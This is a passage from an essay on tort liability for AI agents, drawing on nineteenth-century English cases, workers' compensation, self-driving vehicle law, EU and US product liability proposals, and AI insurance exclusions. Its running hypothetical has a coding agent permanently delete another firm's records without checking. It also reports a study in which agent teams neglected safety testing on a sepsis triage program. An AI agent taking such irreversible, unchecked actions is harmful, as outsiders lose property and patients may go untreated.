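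The deployer of an AI agent resembles the stable owner. It supplies the same agent to many customers, has a large say in which tools the agent can use, and can withdraw it. The user, like the stable's customer, chooses the destination. The developer is more like the coachman's driving teacher, who would not usually be liable for a former pupil's accidents.

The comparison with *Quarman* works best for private users. A business that connects an agent to its own files and payment systems controls much more than the ladies did, because it decides what the agent can access. The agent also does the business's own work, often in place of an employee. An outsider who suffers a loss usually knows which business they were dealing with, but may not know which company supplied its software.

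The best rule would therefore make a business user liable to outsiders for its AI agent, and let the business recover from the deployer if the fault lay in something the deployer controls. When the user is a private person, the deployer should be directly liable. English courts already accept that a worker can have two masters. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal made two firms share liability for a fitter's mate whose work both were entitled to supervise.

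A developer should be liable as master only if it also runs the agent, as some developers do. This rule would not help the victims of an untraceable agent, because they cannot find its master.

### Do agents watch one another?

Many firms now use teams of agents, and they might assume, as Shaw did of railwaymen, that team members will catch one another's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something close to this by giving the same programming task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models.

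In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Programs built by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than those built by teams, after adjusting for differences between models. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the gap was about 59 points.

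The researchers used another AI model to read the agents' records. With Mythos Preview, for example, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Agents tended to keep to their own part of the job. Across the five models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

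The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The evidence is weaker for the second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety with all five models, but the lack of checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them. The results also may not apply to other companies' models.

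The experiment is not direct evidence about Shaw's railwaymen, who had a reason to watch one another because a colleague's mistake could kill them. An agent loses nothing when a patient dies, so it is even riskier for a firm to rely on agents to supervise one another. A court deciding whether a deployer had taken reasonable care could ask whether the deployer had made any agent or person responsible for checking the whole job.

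### The deleted records

Suppose first that the customer had asked a human technician to tidy its storage, and the technician had carelessly deleted the supplier's records. If the technician was liable for the £400,000 loss, the customer would be too, and the supplier would not have to show that the customer's managers had done anything wrong.

Because the customer used an agent, the supplier has to find a careless person under the present law, and there may not be one. If a court instead treated the deletion as the customer's act and applied a human standard, it would ask whether a careful technician would have permanently deleted another firm's records without checking. A careful technician probably would not have, so the supplier could prove carelessness without knowing anything about the model.

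A human standard would not remove the supplier's other obstacle, which is the courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial loss.

If a team of agents caused harm, a court that judged each agent separately might find no carelessness. For example, one agent might list every file that nobody had opened for a year, and another might delete everything on the list, each doing its own part sensibly. The court would do better to judge the team's work as if one technician had done all of it, much as Srinivasan and colleagues compared each team with a single agent.

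If the supplier won, the cap in the deployer's contract could leave the customer with almost all the loss. The customer would then have a strong reason to insist on an agent that asks before deleting anything. The deployer could make that the default for all its customers, but the cap would give it little financial reason to do so.

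## Strict liability for dangerous machines

Under strict liability, even a careful defendant has to pay for the harm they cause. In the 1860s English judges adopted such a rule for reservoirs and then applied it to steam engines. Most railways escaped it because Parliament had given them permission to run their engines.

### Rylands v Fletcher

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for it. The builders came across old mine shafts filled with soil and did not take reasonable care over them. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts, ran along disused workings and flooded a nearby mine that Thomas Fletcher was working.

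The mill owners had taken no part in the construction and knew of no danger, and people were not usually liable for an independent contractor's mistakes. The Court of Exchequer Chamber still held the owners liable in 1866. Justice Blackburn said that someone who, for his own purposes, collects on his land a thing likely to do damage if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". His other examples included straying cattle and fumes from an alkali works. The owner might be excused if the victim was to blame or the cause was an act of God.

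When the House of Lords decided *Rylands v Fletcher* in July 1868, Lord Cairns agreed with the lower court but added that the rule covered a "non-natural use" of land. If water had collected naturally on the land and seeped into Fletcher's mine, he said, Fletcher would have had to protect himself. Lord Cranworth said that a person who brought the water there was responsible "however careful he may have been".

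Two disasters may have influenced the judges. In 1852 a badly designed dam collapsed at Holmfirth in Yorkshire and killed 78 people. In 1864 another dam burst and flooded Sheffield, killing at least 238. After Holmfirth, Parliament authorised new reservoirs only if their builders accepted a duty to compensate victims. Rylands and Horrocks had built on private land and needed no Act of Parliament, so the duty did not apply to them.

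The legal historian Brian Simpson thought the common law was filling this gap. The Lords' judgments do not mention either disaster, but a later House of Lords case published by judy.legal gives his view some support. Blackburn had referred to burst waterworks reservoirs, and Cairns, as a barrister, had advised on compensation after the second disaster. The mill's reservoir was also large, with a capacity of over four million gallons.

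### Sparks from railway engines

Steam locomotives threw out sparks and burning coals that set fire to crops, woods and buildings. Wilde (2019), in *Railway Sparks*, describes the evidence engineers gave to a House of Lords committee in 1836. Brunel said that the Liverpool and Manchester line looked red in the dark from fallen cinders. The company found it worthwhile to pay the owners of burnt haystacks and keep quiet about the fires.

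A wire mesh called a spark arrester could catch the cinders, but it obstructed the draught and weakened the engine. The committee therefore decided against making arresters compulsory. It proposed that railways pay for all fire damage through a short, cheap procedure, which would give them a reason to adopt any useful invention. Parliament did not act on the proposal.

The courts dealt with the claims instead, and in the 1840s they held defendants liable only for negligence. Baron Bramwell tried to go further after sparks from the Taff Vale Railway burned eight acres of woodland in Wales. Everyone accepted that the company had done everything practicable to make the engine safe. The landowner's lawyers compared the engine to a tiger, whose keeper must pay for any harm it does. In 1858 Bramwell held the company liable, reasoning that if engines regularly started fires despite every precaution,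 running them was blameworthy in itself. He called this negligence, but Wilde thinks he was trying to establish strict liability.

A higher court reversed the decision in 1860. It held in *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* that a railway that Parliament had authorised to use locomotives was not liable for a fire started by sparks if it had taken every precaution that science could suggest and had managed the engine without negligence. This defence is called statutory authority.

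The judges relied on *R v Pease* (1832), a prosecution for public nuisance. Locomotives on the Stockton and Darlington Railway had frightened horses on a road beside the line, and the horses had overturned carriages. The court held that Parliament had authorised the engines, must have expected some unavoidable harm and presumably thought the railway worth it. Bramwell had refused to apply this reasoning to sparks, because he did not believe Parliament had meant to let a railway "throw lighted coals on adjoining land".

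A railway without this defence could be liable even if it had been careful. The Festiniog Railway's Act of 1832 did not provide for locomotives, and sparks from one of its engines burned a haystack and the building that housed it. In *Jones v Festiniog Railway*, Blackburn applied his rule from *Rylands* and said that the company was liable "though no actual negligence be shewn". If an equally careful railway with statutory authority to run locomotives had burned the haystack, the owner would have received no money.

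Scholars have argued over who gave the railways this protection. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase used it as an example of government action that left victims to bear the losses an activity caused. Simpson replied that judges had created the defence and that there was no evidence Parliament had deliberately chosen it. Coase answered that Parliament could have changed the rule and mostly chose not to. Wilde agrees with Simpson about the origin of the defence, but finds that by the 1900s MPs with railway interests knew how useful it was and worked to preserve it.

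### The Railway Fires Act 1905

A farmer who wanted compensation from an authorised railway had to argue about locomotive design with some of the country's leading engineers. Companies told juries that spark arresters were out of date or that other devices worked as well. A speaker at the Bedfordshire Chamber of Agriculture said that if companies had to pay for every fire started by sparks, they would soon find a way to prevent the fires without weakening their engines.

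Arthur Jeffreys, an MP and landowner, promoted a bill to make railways pay for burnt crops. Opponents said the companies had already compensated landowners when they built the lines. Supporters replied that many farmers were tenants who had received none of that money. The bill became law at the fourth attempt, after a committee made large concessions to the companies.

The *Railway Fires Act, 1905*, in the Irish Statute Book, stopped railways from using their statutory powers as a defence when they burned farmland or crops, but only for claims of £100 or less. The Act covered woods, orchards and fences, but excluded moorland, buildings and stacked crops. It would not have covered the haystack or the building at Festiniog.

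Farmers had seven days to tell the company that they intended to claim. In return for its new liability, the company could enter neighbouring land to clear vegetation if it paid for the intrusion. A landowner with a loss above the Act's limit could claim part of it under the Act, but had to prove negligence to recover the rest. Parliament raised the limit to £200 in 1923. The next increase, to £3,000, came in 1981, thirteen years after British Rail's last scheduled steam service.

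### A machine that cannot pay for its damage

Bramwell returned to the subject in 1880, after sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a haystack. The engine's owner hoped for the same protection as a railway, but in *Powell v Fall* the Court of Appeal found no statutory exemption. Bramwell said the courts had wrongly decided both *Pease* and *Vaughan*. He argued that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it caused if it earned enough to cover it, and that a machine that did not earn enough was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

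Bramwell had explained the reasoning in *Bamford v Turnley* (1862). The public consists of individuals, he argued, so an activity benefits the public only if the gains to some people exceed the losses to others. His test was whether one person who received all the gains and bore all the losses would come out ahead. If so, the winners can afford to compensate the losers, and if not, the activity has no public benefit to justify the damage.

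Suppose that one run of an engine earns its operator £6 before any spending on fire precautions. Without precautions, its sparks cause an average of £10 of damage to neighbouring farms. Spending £3 on precautions reduces the average damage to £5. Whether the operator runs the engine, and whether it takes precautions, depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Operator's result with care | Operator's result without care | Operator's choice | Overall gain or loss |
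|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | £3 | £6 | Run without care | −£4 |
| Negligence | £3 | −£4 | Run with care | −£2 |
| Strict liability | −£2 | −£4 | Do not run | £0 |

The negligence rule rightly leads the operator to spend £3 to prevent £5 of damage. But the operator still makes £3 from the run and goes ahead with it, although the neighbours still lose £5 and society as a whole loses £2. More care would not help if the operator has already taken every precaution worth its cost. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay the £5 and would cancel the run.

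If the run earned £9, it would be worth making, and the operator would make it under either rule. The only difference would be whether the operator or the farmers bore the remaining £5.

Coase's work suggests an objection to strict liability. A farmer who is paid in full for burnt crops has no reason to keep them away from the line. Suppose that leaving a strip of land bare costs the farmer £1 and cuts the remaining damage from £5 to £1. The run then costs £5 (£3 for care, £1 for the strip and £1 of damage) and earns £6, so it is worth making. The farmer would leave the strip bare under negligence to avoid a larger loss, but under strict liability would need some other reason, such as a payment from the railway.

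A railway and a farmer could probably agree on a price, and the 1905 Act let companies clear the land themselves. A van's owner cannot negotiate with every pedestrian in a city, so the objection is stronger for neighbours and customers than for strangers.

Raw stresses that Bramwell was less generous to injured workers. He may have thought that a worker, unlike the owner of a wood, had agreed to the risks. But a train guard had no more control over a distant signalman than a landowner had over sparks, and a railway that did not pay for its guards' injuries might also run trains that cost more than they earned once those injuries were counted.

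### Wing and the motor bus

After *Powell*, lawyers expected strict liability to apply to motor vehicles too, but the Court of Appeal decided otherwise in *Wing v London General Omnibus Company* (1908). The plaintiff was riding in a motor bus when it skidded on a greasy road at about 5 miles an hour and hit an electric lamp post. She hurt her foot getting out. There was no evidence of careless driving, but the jury thought the company had created a nuisance by running a vehicle it knew was likely to skid.

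The court found for the company. The judges said that all vehicles had defects, and that motor buses had better brakes than horse-drawn buses and no horses that could take fright. They also said it was not a court's job to decide which kind was safer.

Bramwell's argument applied even if the motor bus was safer, because he wanted the operator to pay for whatever damage remained after it had taken care. The operator of a safer bus would have less to pay. Blackburn had given a better reason for treating roads differently, which was that people who use them accept some unavoidable danger. That is fair enough between two drivers who put each other at similar risk, but less fair to a pedestrian, who runs most of the risk and does little to endanger the driver. But negligence has remained the general rule for road accidents in England.

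According to Estates Gazette, the *Rylands* rule almost died out in the twentieth century, as judges read "natural" use of land broadly.

### Did lenient rules subsidise industry?

The American legal historian Morton Horwitz argued that courts in England and the United States changed the law to help nineteenth-century industry. In his account, people had generally been strictly liable for the harm they caused, until judges replaced strict liability with negligence so that new businesses would not have to pay for all their accidents.

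In the engine example, the subsidy would be the £5 of damage that the careful operator leaves the neighbours to bear.

Critics reply that judges disagreed with one another, as Bramwell's career shows, and that many came from landed families with little reason to favour industry. They add that some of the rules that protected businesses were older than the Industrial Revolution. Their strongest reply is that strict liability had never been the general rule. Many injured people had previously had no claim, so negligence law often made businesses pay more than before.

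The spark cases do not fit Horwitz's account neatly either. Judges held railways to a demanding standard in the 1840s, and in 1868, when the network was already large, they confirmed that a company running an engine without statutory authority was strictly liable. But most companies had statutory authority, which exempted them from that rule, and courts gradually became more willing to accept their excuses for not fitting spark arresters. So farmers were in effect subsidising the railways, whether or not any judge intended it.

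### Which AI agents are dangerous enough?

The rule in *Rylands* would rarely help someone harmed by an AI agent, because it applies to things that escape from land. In *Read v Lyons* (1947) the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. Later decisions confined the rule to damage to land and property, so the family of the pedestrian killed by the delivery van could not use it either. Strict liability for AI would need new legislation or a court willing to depart from precedent.

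American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Herbosch cites a proposal by the law professor Renee Henson to extend this category to AI. That seems too broad, since one agent might draft emails while another with the same underlying model controls a chemical plant. A court can judge the danger better from an agent's access to machinery, money or other people's data than from the fact that it is AI.

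A better test would be whether the agent still exposes outsiders to a serious risk after everyone has taken reasonable care. A self-driving vehicle or an agent that can shut down part of a power grid would probably meet this test, but an agent that tidies a copy of its user's own files would not.

American courts also tend not to call an activity abnormally dangerous if many people do it. This would exclude ordinary AI agents from that category as they became common, much as English judges came to treat the motor bus as an ordinary vehicle. The exception is hard to defend on Bramwell's reasoning, because an agent does not become less harmful when millions of people use it.

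### Who should pay?

Herbosch would make the developer strictly liable, but not the doctor, driver or business that uses the agent. The user's liability would depend on what they knew, including what the developer had told them about the agent's limits. This would give the developer a reason to explain those limits, because it could share the damages with a user who ignored a clear warning. An outsider, such as a patient who does not know that an AI has read a scan, can do little to avoid the harm and should have a claim against both the developer and the user.

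This leaves a problem like the one with the £6 run, because a careful business that uses an agent far too often would pay nothing for the remaining harm. The developer could correct this by adding the expected damage to the price of each task. But if it charged every customer the same price, someone who used the agent to sort holiday photographs would help pay for the damage expected from someone who used it to move money.

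Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, divides AI into systems that carry out programmed tasks and systems that learn from their surroundings and act on their own judgment. The ordinary rules would apply to programmed systems, with product liability for makers and negligence for users. If a system caused harm through its own judgment, a court would weigh whether the maker or the user had more influence on the decision. The drawback is that the victim might need expert evidence about how a model reached a decision, one of the main burdens that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

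Product liability is also only partly strict. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly made steering wheel that jams, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A design defect affects every copy, and the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The third kind is an inadequate warning about a risk that the maker knew of or could have foreseen.

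Most faults in an AI model affect every copy, so they look like design defects, and a dispute over a reasonable alternative design can closely resemble a negligence case. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect instead. That would make the developer's care irrelevant, although the parties would still argue over whether the data was adequate.

### The fear of deterring useful work

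Strict liability can also stop a worthwhile activity. Suppose the £6 run brings another £4 to people who pay nothing for it, such as shopkeepers in a town on the line. With care, the run is now worth £2 to society (£6 + £4 − £3 − £5), but the operator would still lose £2 under strict liability and cancel it. Herbosch has the same worry about AI that prevents accidents or helps doctors treat future patients, because its developer may not be able to charge for those benefits.

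One response is to reduce the damages. If the law halved them, the operator would make £0.50 by taking care (£6 − £3 − £2.50) and £1 by not taking it (£6 − £5), so the run would go ahead without the precautions. A public subsidy of £3 a run would work better if full damages still applied, because the operator would make £1 with care and lose £1 without it.

Herbosch considers reduced liability but also suggests combining strict liability with subsidies or insurance schemes. On these figures, the combination is better. However, the £4 is hard to measure because developers would have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their products. Where customers already pay for those benefits, there is no case for a subsidy.

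Herbosch also argues that an AI system should not escape liability just because it performs better than a person. If the developer could cheaply improve it further, liability for the remaining accidents gives the developer a reason to do so.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Strict liability works badly against an operator with little money. Suppose the engine's damage comes from a rare £10,000 fire, which happens once in 1,000 runs without care and once in 2,000 with it. The average damage is still £10 a run without care and £5 with it. But if the operator owns only £4,000, it expects to pay £4 a run without care and £2 with it. It would not spend £3 on care to save £2 in liability, so it would run without care and make £2 a run.

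The same operator would take care under a negligence rule, because it would then avoid liability and make £3, rather than the £2 it would make by being careless. Strict liability can therefore lead a judgment-proof operator to take less care than negligence would, unless the law also requires the operator to carry insurance.

Strict liability would not deter the operator of the untraceable agent. The victims could recover their £2 million only if the rule also covered the developer that published the model's weights. That developer may have earned nothing from the downloaded copy. Under such a rule, some developers would probably stop publishing weights, which would protect future victims but also take useful models away from careful users.

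### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A person who suffers harm can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts can consider the product's ability to learn after the sale. The maker of a defective component, such as the driving software in a van, can be liable along with the maker of the whole product.

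The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court must presume a defect unless the company shows otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

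Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although a member state may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would have protected the Midland Railway over the hidden bubble in its wheel. A developer might try to use it for a fault in a model that no known test could detect, and AI is likely to have faults of this kind.

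Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a state is late, victims there will generally have to sue private companies under its older product law, because a directive does not bind private parties by itself.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. Claims against a careless user of AI, rather than its manufacturer, therefore still depend mainly on national law.

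### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The bill would let people sue a developer over a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. A company that deployed someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

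The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to remove these rights. It would go further than California's AB 316, which gives claimants no new ground for suing. But it would not make developers pay for every accident. A claimant who alleged a design defect would still have to show what was wrong with the design.

### The delivery van

If the self-driving van went on sale in the EU after the new rules took effect, the pedestrian's family could claim against its manufacturer and the developer of its driving software. The companies might reply that the van was as safe as people were entitled to expect, because no driver could have stopped in time. English law already allows a similar claim for defective goods under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and a van clearly counts as goods.

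A rule like the one in *Powell v Fall* would be simpler, because the family would have to prove only that the van had killed the pedestrian. It would also give the van's owner more reason to buy the £100 sensor. The sensor is worth £75 to the owner if the chance of having to pay the family's £600,000 is one in four, and would be worth £270 if strict liability raised that chance to nine in ten.

But applying strict liability only to self-driving vans could make the streets more dangerous. Suppose a van with a human driver has a 0.001 chance of killing someone, and a self-driving van with the sensor has a 0.0005 chance. If families can prove carelessness in a quarter of the deaths that human drivers cause, a human-driven van costs its owner an average of £150 in damages (0.001 × ¼ × £600,000). The self-driving van costs £300 (0.0005 × £600,000). A firm that considered only damages would choose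 the human-driven van, even though it is twice as likely to kill someone.

If strict liability covered both, the human-driven van would cost £600 and the self-driving one £300, so the firm would prefer the safer van. That would mean abandoning the rule in *Wing* for ordinary vehicles as well. If Parliament is unwilling to do that, it should be careful about imposing strict liability on AI alone.

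### The deleted records

The EU directive would not help the supplier that lost £400,000 of business records, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes. A family whose photographs the same agent had deleted could have a claim. The AI LEAD Act's definition of harm includes financial injury, so a business might have a stronger claim under it.

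If a general strict liability rule did cover the loss, the supplier would only have to prove that the agent had deleted the records. Making the agent ask before deleting anything would then be worth £400 to whichever company had to pay, which is also its value to society. Under forfeiture, it would be worth £100,000 to that company.

Strict liability is nevertheless harder to justify here than for the van. A developer cannot tell whether a customer's folder contains an old staff rota or records worth £400,000, much as a railway could not know the value of a racehorse unless the owner declared it. Full compensation for every loss would also give the supplier less reason to back up its records, unless courts reduced the damages for its own carelessness.

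Unlike the pedestrian and the van's owner, the supplier and the customer could also agree in advance who would bear the risk.

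## Compensation without proof of fault

A victim who relies on strict liability may still have to go to court, if only to settle the amount. In 1897 Parliament gave workers in several dangerous trades a simpler remedy, a payment on a fixed scale for almost any accident at work.

### The Workmen's Compensation Act 1897

The UK's *Workmen's Compensation Act 1897* made employers pay for personal injury "by accident arising out of and in the course of the employment". The worker had to be at work when the accident happened, and the work had to have created the risk. A railway guard hurt in a collision met both conditions. If a relative boarded the train and attacked him over a family quarrel, he would have been at work, but his injury would arguably not have arisen out of his employment. Claimants did not have to prove carelessness, so it no longer mattered whether the careless person was a fellow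 worker.

*The Workmen's Compensation Act*, a penny guide for workers published by the socialist Fabian Society in 1898, reprints the scale of payments. Injured workers received up to half their average weekly earnings, capped at £1 a week, from the third week. If an accident killed a worker whose family had depended wholly on his wages, the family received three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. A family that had depended on him only partly could receive less.

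The guard crippled by a distant signalman's mistake could get at most £180 under the Act of 1880. Under the 1897 Act he could receive half his annual wages of £60 for as long as he was unable to work. Over twenty years that comes to £600, or half the wages he lost.

A worker who was partly to blame could still claim, unless his "serious and wilful misconduct" had caused the injury. If the Act had been in force at the Harrow collision of 1840, the railway could have refused to pay the family of Simpson, the driver who ignored a red light, but it would still have had to pay the family of the fireman, Dawson.

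The Act applied to railways, factories, mines, quarries and engineering works, and to some work on buildings more than thirty feet high. It did not cover farm workers, seamen, domestic servants or shop assistants. It also would not have covered Charles Priestley, the butcher's servant whose case began the long argument over employers' liability.

Injuries that kept someone off work for less than two weeks did not qualify for compensation. The Fabian Society cited a newspaper report that this rule would have excluded 60% of the people hurt at the Oldbury alkali works over 17 years.

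### What workers and employers gained and gave up

Workers could now usually get a payment without a lawsuit, since an arbitrator settled any dispute. In return they accepted about half their lost earnings and nothing for pain. They could still sue if the employer, or someone the employer was legally responsible for, had been negligent, but they could not collect twice. If they sued and lost, the court could award the fixed payment instead and deduct the costs of the failed lawsuit.

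The Fabian Society advised workers to sue only if they were well paid, badly hurt and almost certain to win. Workmates were often unwilling to give evidence against their employer, and a losing claimant might have to pay the employer's costs.

Employers could no longer avoid paying by showing that nobody had been careless, but they would normally owe at most £300 for a death or £1 a week for an injury. The government hoped for fewer lawsuits, safer workplaces and fewer injured workers living on poor relief. Employers could use their own scheme instead of the Act's only if an official certified that it was at least as generous, and they could not make joining it a condition of employment.

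The scale also made some deaths very cheap for employers. If a worker left no dependants, the employer owed only his medical and burial expenses, up to £10. If the same man was crippled instead, the employer could owe him up to £52 a year for life. Campbell had complained in 1846 that a fatal accident cost a coach proprietor less than an injury, and that was still true for workers without dependants.

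Under the Act, a worker injured in an accident that involved several firms did not have to wait for compensation while the firms argued about who was responsible. A firm that hired a subcontractor for part of its usual work had to compensate the subcontractor's injured employees, and could then recover the money from the subcontractor. If an outsider had caused the injury, the worker could take the fixed payment from the employer, who could recover it from the outsider.

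But employers did not have to insure. If an employer went bankrupt, an injured worker had first claim on any insurance money, but might get nothing if the employer was uninsured. The Fabian Society wanted the state to pay injured workers directly and recover the money from employers who had been negligent or had broken safety laws.

The UK's *Workmen's Compensation Act 1906* extended compensation without proof of fault to "any employment", shortened the minimum absence from two weeks to one, and covered certain diseases. In 1946 Parliament made the scheme part of national insurance, with payments based mainly on how disabled a person was and less on past earnings. Injured workers kept the right to sue, but since 1989 a defendant who pays damages has generally had to reimburse the state for the benefits the victim received.

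### How liability insurance spread

Merchants had insured ships since ancient times, and owners could insure buildings against fire by the seventeenth century, but insurance against injury came later. From the late eighteenth century, artisans paid small weekly sums into friendly societies and drew on them in sickness or old age. By the 1850s railway passengers could buy accident cover for a single trip, but only one passenger in 183 bought it.

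That figure weakens the case for the railway companies' bill of 1863, which would have capped damages and let passengers buy extra cover. More passengers might have bought insurance under a cap than in the 1850s, when they could sue for full damages, but most probably would not have.

Liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else, appeared in the late nineteenth century, at first for employers whose workers might sue them. Well into the twentieth century, lawyers doubted whether people could legally insure themselves against the consequences of their own wrongdoing. Parliament decided that the insurance protected victims, and made it compulsory for drivers in 1930 and for employers in 1969.

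Insurance may also have made courts more generous. The judge Lord Denning said that injured people ought to be paid from the insurance fund, but that this could happen only if the driver was liable. He said that "the judges see to it that he is liable" for this reason, unless the driver can prove a high standard of care. Few judges have said this so openly, and the official view is that insurance should not affect the result.

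Insurance can weaken the reason to be careful. Suppose that, under strict liability, a £100 sensor would save a delivery van's owner £300 in expected damages. If an insurer pays the damages and charges every owner the same premium, the sensor saves its owner nothing. The owner gets the £300 only if the insurer lowers the premium to match the reduced risk.

### The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

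Britain already has a law under which an insurer pays first for harm done by an autonomous machine. Part 1 of the 2018 Act, *Automated vehicles* (2022), covers accidents caused by a vehicle that is driving itself, meaning that nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If the vehicle is insured, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. Some public bodies are exempt from motor insurance and must pay for accidents their own vehicles cause.

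This is strict liability with ordinary damages, so it is more generous than the fixed scale of 1897. When someone dies, the law treats the death as if the insurer had caused it by a "wrongful act, neglect or default", almost the same words as in Lord Campbell's Act. A victim who was partly to blame receives less.

The insurer also has to pay for damaged property, up to a limit, but not for the vehicle itself or for goods it was carrying for hire. An owner who neglects a safety-critical software update may lose the right to claim for his own injuries. The insurer would still have to pay an injured pedestrian, but could recover the money from the owner if the policy allowed it.

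After settling the claim, the insurer can recover from anyone else liable to the victim. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a December 2025 call for evidence from the Department for Transport, gives the examples of another driver who was careless and the vehicle's producer. The insurer may then have to prove what went wrong inside the driving model. It is better placed to do this than a bereaved family, because it can afford experts, may have seen other accidents involving the same software, and can wait years for its money.

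The department also expects self-driving vehicles to record when they start and stop driving themselves and when they detect a collision. If nobody was careless and the vehicle was not defective, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it over its customers' premiums, whereas the passenger hurt by the flawed wheel in *Readhead* had to bear it alone.

The vehicle must have at least partly caused the accident, so a victim may still have to argue about causation. An insurer could deny that the vehicle was a cause if, for example, a pedestrian fell from a footbridge onto a van that was driving perfectly.

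The rule has had no practical effect so far. It applies only to vehicles on an official list, and the government's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still showed none in May 2026.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 should eventually change that. It deals mainly with safety, including how officials authorise self-driving vehicles and investigate accidents. According to Interface, it also shifts criminal responsibility for how such a vehicle drives from the person inside to the manufacturer or software developer. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the whole Act to come into force from late 2027. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes ten draft safety principles that were open for comment until 9 September 2026.

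The part of the 2024 Act on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Companies can also apply to run pilots without a safety driver, and Jones Day says vehicles in these pilots need to be on the 2018 Act's list. Insurers could therefore become liable under the 2018 Act before the rest of the 2024 Act is in force.

Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. They used ordinary private-hire licences, so each car had a driver who was legally responsible for the journey. No operator in London had completed the first stage of getting a driverless permit. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no European city had a fully driverless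 passenger service.

### The delivery van

The pedestrian killed by the van did not work for the delivery firm, so the 1897 Act would not have covered the death. If its formula were applied anyway, with no upper limit, three years' earnings at £36,000 a year would come to £108,000, or 18% of the family's £600,000 loss.

If the van were on the official list and driving itself, its insurer would owe the family the full £600,000 under the 2018 Act. The next table, which leaves out legal costs, compares both schemes with a negligence claim that the family has a one-in-four chance of winning.

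| Rule | Family's average payment | What the £100 sensor saves the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | £150,000 | £75 |
| 1897 formula alone | £108,000 | £54 |
| 1897 formula, with a right to sue | £231,000 | £115.50 |
| 2018 Act | £600,000 | £300 |

On average, the family would receive less under the formula alone than by suing, although some families would prefer a guaranteed £108,000 to a one-in-four chance of £600,000. The formula alone would also give the owner too little reason to buy the sensor.

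Keeping the right to sue, as the 1897 Act did, would raise the average payment to £231,000, because a quarter of families would win £600,000 and the rest would fall back on £108,000. That would be just enough to make the sensor worth its price.

The 2018 Act does best on both counts, but the £300 saving goes to the insurer. The owner benefits only if the insurer charges less for vans with the sensor.

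### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 Act works because motor insurance is compulsory. A firm whose AI agent tidies files or sends payments has no similar duty to insure, so any cover depends on what insurers choose to sell.

Some insurers have been withdrawing cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to Fenwick, a law firm. Businesses buy these policies to cover injuries and damage to outsiders. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that insurers had asked for a way to deal with a fast-developing risk. It distinguishes generative AI, which produces things such as text and code, from AI that processes data and makes decisions. The exclusion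 might therefore apply to the coding agent that deleted the supplier's records but not to the van's driving software.

Insurers do not have to use the exclusion. Jones Day (2026) also notes that a cyber or property policy may still pay for some AI losses, such as lost business after a logistics platform fails. The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. Carrier Management (2026) reports that this exclusion is meant for policies covering company directors, people who manage money for others, and professional mistakes. An expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) thought some insurers would instead cover AI risks for an extra premium.

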